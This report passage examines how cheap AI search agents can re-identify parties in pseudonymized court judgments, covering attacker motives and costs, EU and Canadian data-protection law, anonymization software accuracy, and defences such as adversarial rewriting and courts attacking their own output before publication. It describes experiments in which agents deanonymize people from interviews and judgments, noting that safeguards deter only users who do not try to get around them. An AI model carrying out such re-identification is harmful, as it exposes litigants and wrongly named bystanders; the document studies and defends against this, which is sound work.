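A data broker, which sells information about large numbers of people, might accept a precision of 72% if the people it describes rarely see their files. Employers and landlords who screen applicants want to know whether a given name appears in a lawsuit. They could look it up in an index that a broker had built once, instead of searching 100,000 judgments for each applicant. An applicant rejected because of somebody else's case may never learn why. Nyffenegger and colleagues also mention unfair treatment by insurers.

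Some commercial uses need only companies' names. Deuber and colleagues suggest that a rating service could estimate how often people have to sue a particular insurer before it pays. A few errors would matter less in such a statistic than in a file about one person.

Extortionists have little reason to care about precision, because someone wrongly linked to a crime may also pay to have the link removed. The cost of the search is what makes it hard for them to profit. If they charged 19 euros, as Globe24h did, almost half of the 3,450 people named in the example would have to pay to cover a $30,000 search, treating a euro as a dollar. Filtering first, or charging more in the most embarrassing cases, would make it easier to profit.

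Lermen and colleagues expect governments to use such methods against dissidents who post under pseudonyms. A government looking for refugees in asylum judgments would have similar motives and could search records that outsiders cannot.

Lower prices would change little for journalists, who usually care about one case and can call people and check documents before publishing a name. Reporters did this after the clues pointed to a particular US judge.

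Researchers want to know how many parties they could identify, and don't need to publish names. They also work under restrictions that other users can ignore. d'Entremont and colleagues report that their ethics board's requirements limited how they could run their test, so an attacker might have found more people.

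## Does cheap re-identification change a judgment's legal status?

In the EU, a judgment that was legally anonymous for its readers can become personal data when language models make searching easier. This mostly applies when identifying a litigant requires combining scattered public sources. If a newspaper named her in its story about the case, the judgment was probably personal data before language models existed. If no public source connects her to the case, easier searching still won't identify her. Little changes for the court, which normally keeps the original file and can identify her anyway.

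### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Sánchez and colleagues quote the test for "identifiable" from Recital 26, part of the law's preamble. One has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, by the holder of the data or by someone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost and time, given the available technology and how it is developing.

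The recital sets no threshold in euros or hours, and a judgment's status under it can change while the text stays the same. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, state that the risk of identification need not be zero but must be insignificant in reality. If the risk later rises above that level, the data becomes personal again, and whoever is responsible for processing it is accountable for what they do with it. A web search counts as one of the "means" of identification.

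### Three rulings from Luxembourg

In *Breyer* (2016), Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sought to stop federal government websites from storing his IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection. The site operators could see which address had visited, but only his internet provider knew whose it was. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest in storing* (2016), the address was personal data for a site's operator if the operator had legal means of identifying him with the provider's information. The court excluded means that the law prohibits or that require "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power", according to the passage quoted in Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on dynamic IP addresses touches fundamental DP law questions*.

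The facts of *OC v Commission* (2024) come closest to those of a pseudonymized judgment. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had issued a press release about alleged fraud by an unnamed Greek scientist with a research grant, and a German journalist worked out who she was. The General Court dismissed her claim for damages because an investigative journalist with special knowledge was not an "average reader" (European Law Blog, 2024).

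The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024). The press release had given the scientist's sex and nationality, her father's occupation, the size of the grant and the location of the project's host institution. Together, these details could identify her, particularly to people in her field. The EDPB concludes that because a press release is meant for journalists, including those who research better than most people, one has to ask what they could find out.

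*EDPS v SRB* (2025) arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) recounts that the SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the commenters' names. The comments carried codes that only the SRB could match to people.

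Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes the main holdings. The comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The SRB's duty to inform people of the recipients of their data depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the data, not on what Deloitte could find out later. But the judges accepted that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it.

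### One judgment, as searching gets cheaper

Suppose the court in the invented vet's case removed the town's name, Tarnbridge, but left in the name of the region, which has 80 veterinary clinics. The table compares three situations.

| What is publicly available | Searching by hand | Searching with an agent | Does cheaper searching change the judgment's status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper article that names her and describes the dismissal | A few minutes | A few minutes | No, she was already identifiable |
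| Archived staff pages of all 80 clinics | About 20 hours | Perhaps an hour | Probably |
| Nothing that connects her to the case | Hopeless | Hopeless | No, strangers still cannot identify her |

In the second situation, a reader would compare old and new staff pages to find a woman who left a clinic in the right month. At 15 minutes per clinic that takes 20 hours, or EUR 600 at EUR 30 an hour. A court in 2016 might well have called this disproportionate. If an agent reads two pages per clinic, at 5,000 tokens each and $2 per million tokens, the reading costs

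80 × 2 × 5,000 × $2/1,000,000 = $1.60.

A cost of $1.60 is clearly not disproportionate, but the agent would also have to re-identify parties reliably. The experiments on interviews give little reason to assume that it can, since longer searches did not help much there.

Falling costs also affect who bothers to look. d'Entremont and colleagues write the risk of re-identification as

R = P(A) × P(D|A),

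where P(A) is the probability that someone attacks and P(D|A) is the probability that the attack succeeds. Suppose that people try to identify the claimant in one pseudonymized judgment in 500 and succeed in 5% of those attempts. The risk for an average litigant is then 0.01%. If a data broker runs an agent over the whole collection with the same success rate, P(A) becomes 1 and the risk rises to 5%, although no individual attack has become any better.

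It is unsettled whether 5% is "insignificant". For their test on Google searches, d'Entremont and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.47%, based partly on the safeguards that recipients of the data would have to follow. Readers of a published judgment follow no such safeguards. The researchers thought the low cost per match would not deter anyone, but they still considered the risk insignificant because they had found so few people. A lawyer who shows that an attempt costs only 30 cents would therefore still have to show that enough attempts succeed to make the risk significant.

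Practical obscurity also depends on nobody caring enough to try to identify the parties, and the EDPB warns against relying on that. Motives are hard to assess and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. A name's value to an attacker matters only insofar as it makes up for the cost and effort of finding it, so when a search costs a dollar or two, curiosity is enough of a motive.

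### Does it depend on who holds the judgment?

The argument for treating a pseudonymized judgment as personal data follows *OC*. A court publishes for everyone, including journalists and people who know the litigant's line of work. If some of them can work out who she is with an ordinary web search, she is identifiable, even if the average reader could not.

The reply, following *EDPS v SRB*, is that the same text can be personal data for the court, which has the key to the names, and anonymous for a legal publisher or a university, which does not. This is right as a general rule but much less convincing for judgments. The comments that Deloitte received in that case were not public and no newspaper had reported who wrote them, so an outsider needed the SRB's list to find out. The information that identifies someone in a judgment may be on the open web, where the publisher and the university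 can find it as easily as anyone else.

According to the EDPB, data also becomes personal, indirectly, for an organization that is reasonably likely to pass it on to someone who can identify the person. A free case-law website lets anyone read its judgments, so it could not defend itself by saying that it has no interest in names. A researcher who studies judgments on a closed computer and shares only statistics would have a better argument that the data is not personal.

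The reply works best when no public source names the litigant, as in many custody disputes. Even then, her neighbours may recognize the story. The EDPB lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who may be relevant, but adds that nobody has to consider every group in every case. If neighbours always counted, almost any detailed judgment would be personal data, no matter how much effort a search takes.

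The draft also sets out three technical criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous:

1. **No Record Isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of details about one person.
2. **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect the person's record with another record about the same person.
3. **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

Nearly every judgment fails the first criterion, since hardly any two disputes share the same facts. Failing a criterion only means that further analysis is needed, which for judgments will mostly concern linkage. The EDPB considers linkage unlikely where the information has not been recorded elsewhere, which is consistent with the finding that attacks on judgments fail without a matching source.

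### The rules in late 2026

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December.

The GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed either, although the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would no longer have been personal data for an organization that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have helped case-law databases considerably.

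The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they wanted the definition to state what personal data is "instead of what it is not". The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Instead of a revised definition, an explanatory note from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, describes a new Article 29a on pseudonymization and identification. A later revision added a paragraph on what happens when the holder passes the data on.

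Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. According to its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb has analysed over 1,000 amendments proposed there, so the definition could still change.

### Courts: the GDPR without the usual supervisor

Courts must follow the GDPR, but Article 55(3) bars data-protection authorities from supervising them when they act in their judicial capacity. In *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), a Dutch court had let a journalist see documents from a case. The Court of Justice read the exception broadly and held that it covers a court's decisions about what to tell the press, so it probably also covers publishing judgments online.

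A litigant who thinks a judgment reveals too much therefore usually has to complain to the judiciary itself, for example by writing to the Registrar in Luxembourg or the designated judge at the French Cour de cassation. Her best argument may be that the GDPR allows only as much personal data as the purpose requires. If the region and the number of clinics played no role in the ruling, the court had no need to publish them. This argument predates AI agents, but cheap searching makes it more urgent because a detail that nobody could use in 2016 may now lead to her name.

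The change may also affect how courts describe their judgments. The EDPB wants organizations to stop describing data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. Courts across Europe call judgments "anonymized" even though they often fail this standard.

### Databases that reuse judgments

The consequences are greater for legal publishers, AI companies and universities, which data-protection authorities do supervise. As long as a judgment is anonymous for them, the GDPR does not apply and they may copy it freely. Once it is personal data, they need a legal basis for keeping it, and a further exemption if it describes someone's health, religion or sex life. Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions even more, allowing a private organization to process it only if the law authorizes this or an official authority controls the processing. Exemptions for journalism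 and research help some databases but vary by country.

The problem is worse for a large collection, because under the draft guidelines a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data counts as personal data throughout unless its holder treats the two parts separately. In the invented collection of 100,000 judgments, where 5% of the parties are identifiable, the other 95,000 judgments would fall under the GDPR because of those 5,000. To separate them, the holder would have to find out which parties are identifiable. The obvious way is to run a re-identification agent over every judgment, which would give the holder the list of names that the courts tried to prevent.

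Terms of use are not enough to avoid this. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one, since the parties can change or ignore it, whereas people can generally be assumed to obey the law. But that assumption fails if there is evidence that nobody enforces the rule or that people have already broken it in similar situations. Globe24h republished Canadian judgments despite CanLII's terms, which would count against any database that relied on its users' promises.

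Even a litigant with rights against a company that runs a database may find them hard to use. If the company cannot identify her, Article 11 of the GDPR does not require it to find out who she is just to answer her. She can supply the missing information, but that means telling the company that she is the person in the judgment.

### Who pays for poor masking?

On 1 October 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay OC EUR 50,000, as FRA's *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025) records. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* explains that OLAF had breached several data-protection principles, including necessity. Publishing a story about someone can therefore be expensive even if it omits her name. But the case also involved the presumption of innocence and inaccurate statements about OC, and the publication was a press release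 by investigators, not a judgment. A litigant whose court described the facts correctly and had a duty to publish them would have a weaker claim.

Deuber and colleagues noted that some German courts have rejected complaints about poor anonymization because they considered initials sufficient. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *OC*, where the press release did not contain even initials. It also looks dated, because real initials gave the least protection of the masks in the German experiment. A litigant could now argue that a court should know initials are weak protection, but she would still have to show that the initials, rather than her lawyer or a newspaper, revealed her identity.

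Switzerland is outside the EU, so its own state liability law applies, with separate cantonal rules for cantonal courts. At the federal level, the Confederation must compensate people for damage that its officials unlawfully cause, even if no official was at fault. This covers financial loss, such as when a litigant can prove she lost her job because she was re-identified. Compensation for a violation of her personality rights, which is closer to what most litigants suffer, requires fault and a serious violation. Fault is fairly easy to show if a clerk overlooked a name, but much harder if the clerk followed the court's guidelines and an AI agent combined the remaining facts. As the risks become better known, however, the guidelines may start to look negligent.

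### Canada's "serious possibility"

Canadian law applies a similar test. In *Gordon v. Canada* (2008), the Federal Court held that information is about an identifiable person if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify that person from it, alone or together with other available information. A journalist had asked for Health Canada's database of suspected drug side effects. The department released most of it but withheld each patient's province, and the judge upheld that decision because readers could otherwise have matched the entries with sources such as obituaries. d'Entremont and colleagues group this test with the EU's, since both cover realistic possibilities of identification, not every theoretical one.

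Easier searching expands the "other available information." An obituary in a small-town newspaper was available in 2008 to a reader who knew where to look, and an agent can now check hundreds of them. The vet's judgment would probably be treated the same way as in Europe, because the scattered staff pages may now create a serious possibility of identification where the possibility used to be remote.

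Quebec has the most detailed rules. Its privacy statutes count information as anonymized only if it "irreversibly" no longer allows the person to be identified, directly or indirectly (Lucarini and Coutu, 2023, *Generating information with AI may be considered a collection of personal information*). The law qualifies "irreversibly" by what is reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances. Under a 2024 regulation, organizations must consider three criteria similar to the EDPB's, reduce the remaining risk to a very low level, and reassess it regularly as technology changes. A detailed judgment would have difficulty meeting these requirements, because its facts stay online while the tools for linking them improve.

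These privacy rules matter less for Canadian courts than the GDPR does for European ones, because they generally do not govern courts' own judicial records and most Canadian judgments name the parties anyway. They do matter for companies that reuse pseudonymized judgments, such as family and refugee decisions. Re-identification may also affect publication bans. If an agent can link a stepfather's occupation to a village and then to a girl, a newspaper that prints the occupation runs a greater risk of breaking a ban on identifying her.

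A Quebec case suggests that privacy law can also apply to what an AI system produces. A school board had given a company about 300 types of data on its pupils, without their names, to predict which sixth-graders might drop out. In November 2022 the province's privacy regulator held that the software had produced new personal information, which the board had therefore "collected". It rejected the board's argument that it was only making better use of data it already had. As Lucarini and Coutu explain, the board should first have informed the people concerned and assessed the effect on their privacy. By the same reasoning, a Quebec employer that had an AI agent name the people in pseudonymized judgments would be collecting personal information about them, even if every source was public.

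### Is de-identification law out of date?

In *Is Data De-Identification Dead?* (April 2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues that AI has invalidated the premise of de-identification law, which is that data is safe to use once someone has removed the names and tested the result. He points out that earlier Canadian reform proposals would have banned organizations from deliberately re-identifying people. Such a ban does not fit a chatbot that pieces together someone's identity from harmless details while answering a routine question. Geist would accept looser rules on the data that goes into AI systems in exchange for stricter rules on what comes out, including audits of the systems' inferences and limits on disclosing the resulting profiles.

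The point about deliberate acts is persuasive. *AgentDoxx* found that an attacker does not have to ask for a name, so a ban that depends on intent would be hard to enforce.

Geist's broader claim goes further than the evidence on judgments, because it rests on Lermen and colleagues' experiment with forum accounts, not on court decisions. Geist also writes that the legal test assumed a fairly stable technological environment. That may be true of the older Canadian proposals, but Recital 26 expressly mentions technological development, and Quebec requires regular reassessment. The European test can take cheap agents into account without being amended. It is difficult to apply in practice, however, because someone has to reassess millions of judgments that are already online, and the authorities that would normally insist on this cannot supervise the courts that published them.

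## Can software anonymize judgments well enough?

Software can find almost every name in a judgment if its developers trained it on judgments of the same kind. It is much worse at finding the facts that identify people without naming them. Newer tools rewrite those facts, and one of them protected most of the people in a test on interviews. But courts cannot reword a judgment as freely as researchers can reword an interview.

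### How a program finds a name

Most anonymization tools use named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organizations in a text and labels each by type. Phone numbers and licence plates are easy to find with search patterns because they follow fixed formats, and a list of first names catches many people's names. Deußer and colleagues describe tools that combine such patterns and lists with machine learning, including one for Finnish legal texts.

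The machine-learning part labels each word. In "the clinic dismissed Ingrid Vale in May", it marks "Ingrid" as the start of a person's name, "Vale" as its continuation and the other words as not part of a name. It learns this from judgments in which people have marked the names. The same word can need different treatment in different contexts. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Zurich", which the court has to mask in the name of an insurance company but not when it means the city.

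The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles about 7,000 cases a year. A program named Anom2 suggests what to mask, and paralegals decide. Niklaus and colleagues trained new models for Anom2 on more than 100,000 rulings that paralegals had already anonymized. A general multilingual model found 83.8% of what the paralegals had masked, and a model with extra training on Swiss legal texts found 92.6%. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention this improvement as 83% to 93%.

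The models read one sentence at a time, so they may recognize "Vale" in one paragraph and miss it in the next. Anom2 therefore has a second step that masks every occurrence of a term once the model has found one. With this step, both models found about 95%, and the legal training no longer helped. The step also caused more unnecessary masking, and between 14% and 17% of what the software masked was text that the paralegals had left in.

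### What 99% recall leaves behind

A team at the university in Erlangen, Germany, wanted to anonymize judgments without the paralegals. The Bavarian justice ministry commissioned the team's first project in 2020. Stephanie Evert, one of the project's leaders, told heise online that the ministry and the team both initially expected fully automatic anonymization to be unreliable.

*Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?* (Doan Dang and Werner, 2025) points out that human markings that are only 97% right can't be used to measure 99% recall. At least five people therefore marked each judgment, and the team then settled their disagreements. The first set consisted of 570 local-court judgments in tenancy and traffic cases. On the quarter kept for testing, the software found 98.9% of the direct identifiers in tenancy cases and 99.3% in traffic cases.

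Suppose that courts run such software on 1,000 judgments with ten direct identifiers each. At 99% recall, it misses

1,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100

identifiers. If the misses are independent of one another, the share of judgments with at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, which makes 96 judgments. But the misses are not independent, because software that fails to recognize a name usually fails every time. Evert's example is a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for "meadow". The software left the name in throughout the judgment. If every miss were like this, with one name appearing ten times, the 100 misses would affect only ten judgments.

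German courts issue about 1.5 million judgments a year. Adrian, Doan Dang and colleagues warn in *Deep Text Anonymisation* that an error rate of 1% could mean 15,000 leaks a year. That figure assumes only one possible error per judgment. If each judgment had ten identifiers and the software had an independent 1% chance of missing each one, more than 140,000 judgments a year would contain an error.

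The official recall figures also somewhat understate the software's performance. Doan Dang and Werner examined 117 judgments in which the automatic count showed exactly one missed direct identifier. Only 19 of these were real misses. In most of the others, the software had marked a name in two pieces or joined it to its neighbour, the human markings were wrong, or the passage was only a quasi-identifier.

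### The same software in a different court

Recall drops when judgments differ from those the software was trained on. According to FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the final report on the team's second project, a model that found 99.3% of high-risk passages in local-court judgments found only 95.8% in those of a higher regional court. After more training on the new judgments, its recall exceeded 99% in ten of 11 fields of law. The exception was intellectual property, where song titles and authors' names caused errors.

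A few percentage points in a model's miss rate make a large difference to the number of errors. *Unser Prototyp und das Projekt des Bayerischen Justizministeriums ALeKs* (Adrian and Heinrich, 2026) reports that in 236 general civil decisions with 5,544 high-risk passages, the older local-court model missed 239 passages (4.3%) and the retrained model missed 17 (0.3%). Adrian and Heinrich project that over 50,000 such decisions, the older model would miss about 50,600 passages and the retrained model about 3,600.

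The projection uses 50,000 decisions because Bavaria plans to anonymize and publish that many in the coming years. The project began in May 2026, according to the industry association Bitkom (2026), and central offices at the higher regional courts check the results. Its software, ALeKS, contains only the older model, even though the project also covers other courts and fields of law. The checkers are supposed to catch what the software misses. The real number of misses may be lower than projected, since many of the 50,000 decisions may be simpler than the 236 tested.

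### Should a person check the result?

Other justice ministries have also kept a person in the process. Hesse and Baden-Württemberg have used a tool called JANO in civil cases since December 2025. According to Hesse's *Präsentation des Projektes JANO* (2026), the tool finds and groups names, then suggests blacking them out or replacing them, and a person makes the final decision. The presentation gives no accuracy figure. Adrian and Heinrich note that the EU's AI Act requires accuracy figures for high-risk systems but does not class anonymization tools for courts as high-risk. France's Cour de cassation developed its tool through a project named Open Justice. *Online publication of court records* (2020) cites the project's 2019 technical report.

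Evert thinks the human check is a mistake where software has passed a strict test. People overlook names, particularly in long texts, and are unlikely to notice a single name left in a text that is already masked. As the software improves, its users trust it more and read less carefully. A human check also limits how much courts can publish. Fewer than 3% of German judgments are public, largely because manual anonymization costs too much.

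Under Evert's proposal, courts should use fully automatic masking only for the court level, field of law and type of text in which a test has shown that it does better than people, and they should watch for changes in how judges write. Evert does not extend the argument to medicine, where decisions require individual judgment. In anonymization, the criteria for what to mask are relatively clear, so software can be tested against them.

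Ministries give a different reason for keeping the check. If a name slips through, they can hold the person who approved the text responsible. Without that person, it is unclear whether the manufacturer, the ministry or the judge would be responsible. Evert finds this reason understandable but does not consider it evidence that the check makes the result safer.

There is a better argument for human review. A reviewer who can only add masks cannot increase the number of missed names, however inattentive she is, and she might notice "Witness Meadow". She may also know things that the software does not, such as that the local newspaper covered the trial. The danger is that a ministry accepts weaker software because it expects people to catch the errors. On Adrian and Heinrich's projection, Bavaria's reviewers would have to find

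1 − 3,600 / 50,600 ≈ 93%

of the older model's misses just to match what the retrained model does without any reviewer. Evert doesn't give a figure for how many misses reviewers catch, but thinks the probability is low.

According to the final report from Erlangen, the software is at least as good as ordinary manual anonymization in the fields it was trained on. The team that built the software made this comparison, so courts considering fully automatic publication would want an independent one. If that confirms the result, courts could leave names to the software and have people spend their time on the facts.

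### Why finding names is not enough

In July 2026, Germany's information commissioners welcomed AI tools for anonymizing judgments. In their resolution, *KI-Instrumente zur Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen weiterentwickeln!* (Konferenz der Informationsfreiheitsbeauftragten, 2026), they asked developers to permanently rule out re-identification, even as technology advances. A tool that only finds names cannot do this, because the remaining facts may still identify a person.

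The Erlangen software also searches for such facts, but with less success. The table shows its recall on higher-court judgments, as reported by Doan Dang and Werner.

| Type of passage | Recall |
|---|---|
| Names of people | 99.2% |
| Addresses | 98.2% |
| Company names | 92.2% |
| Dates | 83.8% |
| Quasi-identifiers, such as an occupation or a description | 53.0% |

The software may have masked more than 53% of the quasi-identifiers, because this figure counts a passage only if the software also assigned it to the right category. But when Adrian and Heinrich counted all kinds of identifiers together, even the retrained model missed 1,387 of them in the 236 civil decisions, or about six per decision.

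*Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes an experiment in which six people tried to de-anonymize ten real local-court judgments, with 35 minutes for each. The team had chosen judgments with many risky quasi-identifiers. The participants identified no private individuals, but they recognized an insurance company from the format of its case reference and a city from details of its official rent index. They also produced many false matches, including press reports of a similar accident whose date was off by exactly one month.

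This supports the team's view that masking direct identifiers is enough for local-court judgments, but ten judgments are a small sample. If attackers could identify someone in a quarter of such judgments, they would still have a 6% chance of failing on all ten. The attackers were also people with half an hour, so the result may not hold for web-search agents.

Even thorough masking may fail for better-known cases. The same team took 17 published judgments in more prominent cases and masked them again, including quasi-identifiers. Attacks still succeeded on a few, mostly because the press had covered those cases.

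### Software that attacks its own output

Newer tools look for identifying facts by trying to exploit them. In adversarial anonymization, which Robin Staab and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper, one language model reads a text and guesses personal attributes such as the writer's age, occupation or home town. A second model then rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the process repeats. For example, if the first model infers from a mention of the tide that the writer lives by the sea, the second removes that mention, which a search for names would miss.

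Li and colleagues extended this method in May 2026 with AURA, which they designed to protect texts from web-search agents. It works in three stages:

1. An agent with web access reads the text once and adds to the usual eight attributes any others that could identify this particular person.
2. A language model guesses these attributes and rewrites the text until it can no longer infer them. The passages that changed are the risky ones, and AURA cuts them out of the original.
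3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the gaps. AURA chooses the one that reveals the least, and uses the amount of useful content kept to break ties.

The researchers tested it on the 53 Anthropic interviews whose interviewees they had identified in their earlier attack. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewees again from each anonymized version. The ranges in the table cover all three attacking models and, for AURA, different underlying models.

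| Method | People re-identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names with Presidio, a common tool | 26–40 | 96% |
| Ask a model to rewrite the text, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| Ask a model to rewrite the text, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, usual eight attributes only | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, with attributes added for each person | 0–7 | 72–76% |

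Masking names left nearly half or more of the people identifiable, which is consistent with its poor performance in *AgentDoxx*. Most of AURA's added protection came from its choice of which details to look for. When it looked for only the eight standard attributes, it was hardly safer than the older method using the same model, but it kept more of the content.

Another method replaced words at random under a formal privacy guarantee. At its strictest setting, nobody could identify anyone, but the text had no useful content left.

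AURA has no formal guarantee of anonymity, and a stronger attacker might re-identify more people. Its results also come from interviews, where a researcher may accept losing a quarter of the content. The loss was uneven, with one version keeping 95% of the facts about what the interviewees had said but only 75% of those about who they were. In a judgment, facts about who someone is may decide the case.

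### A test on human-rights judgments

*Guardian Agent* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar tool on human-rights judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. GuardianAgent is designed to protect text that people send from a web browser, such as a message to a chatbot. It has five levels, from masking a few words to rewriting whole sentences. A language model tries to guess what is missing, and the tool moves up a level only if a confident guess shares a word with the original. This check stops the tool from reacting to guesses the model made up.

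GuardianAgent removed 94.5% of the sensitive passages that annotators had marked in the judgments, compared with 69.5% for adversarial anonymization and 70.3% for Presidio. Its most elaborate levels contributed little, since it still removed 92.4% when limited to masking and labelling. Simply asking a model to anonymize the text in one pass removed 90.3% and kept slightly more of the original wording.

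Many of the marked passages in judgments are names, dates and places, which masking handles well. The score doesn't measure how many applicants an attacker could still identify, because nobody used web search to try to identify them from the results.

### Hiding the source of a text

Some attackers look for another copy of the text instead of relying on clues. In phrase-search linkage, they take a few words from a de-identified document and search for them in a collection that includes the original. Searching for the sentence quoted in the Lithuanian defamation case worked similarly.

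Phrase search works because long phrases are rarely repeated. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed every phrase of up to eight words in 13,759 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. They found that 93% of the eight-word phrases occurred in only one judgment.

Their defence uses the same index to find phrases that point to a single original, either alone or in combinations of up to three. A small language model then rewords those phrases, and the process repeats until none are left. On 252 judgments, it removed about 99.8% of the linkable phrases, taking under a minute per document on average. When the same model rewrote the text without a list of phrases, it removed only about 40%.

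Two ordinary phrases can be as revealing together as an occupation and a town. When the researchers dealt only with single phrases, 43% of the combinations still pointed to the original.

The method does not protect against an attacker who has the full originals and compares meanings instead of words. A program that does this still ranked the right judgment first in the vast majority of cases, and the researchers had to delete about half the words to stop it. They consider such attacks less urgent, since few attackers have the originals. Rewording also doesn't stop someone from matching a judgment to a newspaper article that tells the same story in different words.

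### When the identifying fact decides the case

Suppose the invented vet from Tarnbridge is also in court over a clause in her contract. The table shows how one paragraph of the ruling changes as the editing gets stronger.

| Version | Text | What a lawyer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Names removed | The claimant is the only vet who operates on horses within 60 km of Tarnbridge. Her contract bars her from practising within 50 km of the clinic for two years. Enforcing it would leave the owners of 900 horses without a surgeon. The clause is against the public interest and void. | A ban is void if it deprives a large area of its only surgeon |
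| Facts made vaguer | The claimant is the only provider of a specialist service in a large rural area. Her contract bars her from working there for two years. Enforcing it would leave her clients without the service. The clause is against the public interest and void. | The same rule, but not how large the area must be or how many clients must depend on her |
| Free rewriting | The claimant has specialist skills. Her contract limits where she may work after leaving. Enforcing it would inconvenience her clients. The clause is void. | Any such ban is void if clients would find it inconvenient |

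The first version omits her name, but only one person fits the description. The third protects her best, but it states a different legal rule because it leaves out that she was the only surgeon. That fact was the reason she won and the easiest way to identify her. A check for factual errors would not catch the omission, because every sentence in the third version is true of her case.

The second version is the best compromise, but it is less useful to lawyers. If another vet has a competitor 45 km away, her lawyer can't tell whether the ruling helps her. The protection is also limited. A local newspaper report on the horse surgeon's victory would match the second version almost as well as the first, because the outcome and the reason for it are clues.

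### May a court publish a paraphrase as its judgment?

Software probably cannot anonymize judgments well enough in Germany. The Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by a working group of the information commissioners, cites a 2015 order of the Federal Constitutional Court under which the courts' duty to publish applies to a decision in its official wording. The Federal Administrative Court does not publish a decision if anonymization would distort it or make it unintelligible.

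"Official wording" cannot mean every word, because the same report quotes an older ruling that requires courts to prepare an anonymized and neutralized version. English family judges may go further by making details vaguer or summarizing quoted messages. In those cases, a judge decides that the change leaves the reasoning intact.

A language model that rewords a whole judgment makes hundreds of wording choices. Lawyers might then argue over the meaning of a phrase that no judge chose, and a lower court might follow that phrase. A judge could check and approve the new text, but she would have to compare it with the original line by line, which could take longer than masking the names by hand.

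A court could publish the paraphrase labelled as a summary, which nobody may cite as the court's own words. This would not fulfil German courts' duty to publish. But for the roughly 97% of German judgments that the public never sees, a summary might be more useful than nothing, as long as the court keeps the original for anyone with a right to read it.

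## What can courts, publishers and AI developers do besides editing the text?

The most useful measure besides editing is probably for courts to run a search agent on each masked judgment before publishing it. Unlike an attacker, the court knows the right name, so it can see at once whether the agent's answer is correct and, if it is, fix the text. Limits on database access slow down mass copying but hardly affect someone who already has the judgment. Prosecutors seem never to have used the UK's re-identification offence, and AI developers' safeguards mainly stop people who use commercial chatbots and don't try to get around them.

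### Attacking a judgment before publishing it

Deuber and colleagues recommended a simple version of this test in 2023, with court staff working in pairs. One person masks a judgment, the other quickly tries to identify the people in it, and they swap roles for the next one. The researchers expected skilled staff to be much faster than their students, but did not test this. A search agent could now attempt the identification for about 30 cents per judgment, or $15,000 for the 50,000 decisions that Bavaria plans to publish.

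The test measures whether strangers could identify a party from public sources. It would not show whether a classmate could recognize a child, because the classmate's knowledge isn't online.

Wrong names are a smaller problem for a court than for an attacker, since the court can discard them. But the court should read them first, because other readers may make the same mistakes. If the agent confidently names Helen Marsh, who has nothing to do with the case, the court could change the detail that points to her. *AgentDoxx* recommends also judging defences by wrong identifications, because a defence that sends an attacker to the wrong person shifts the harm to that person.

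A judgment that passes the test may still be unsafe. If public sources make 5% of the 50,000 Bavarian decisions identifiable, and the agent identifies the parties in half of those, the test would miss 1,250 decisions. Running several different models would catch more of them. Newspapers also often write about a judgment only after its release, so the court would have to repeat the test a few weeks later for cases likely to make the news.

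A successful attack also shows what to mask. In *AgentDoxx*, a language model used the agents' search queries, search results and some of their written reasoning to mark the passages that had helped identify people. The researchers then trained a small open model to mark such passages by itself. It found 52% of the text that the first model had marked, up from 40% before training, and marked much less text unnecessarily. Nobody appears to have trained such a model on judgments, but a court could run one of this size on its own computers.

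### Sending an unpublished judgment to an outside model

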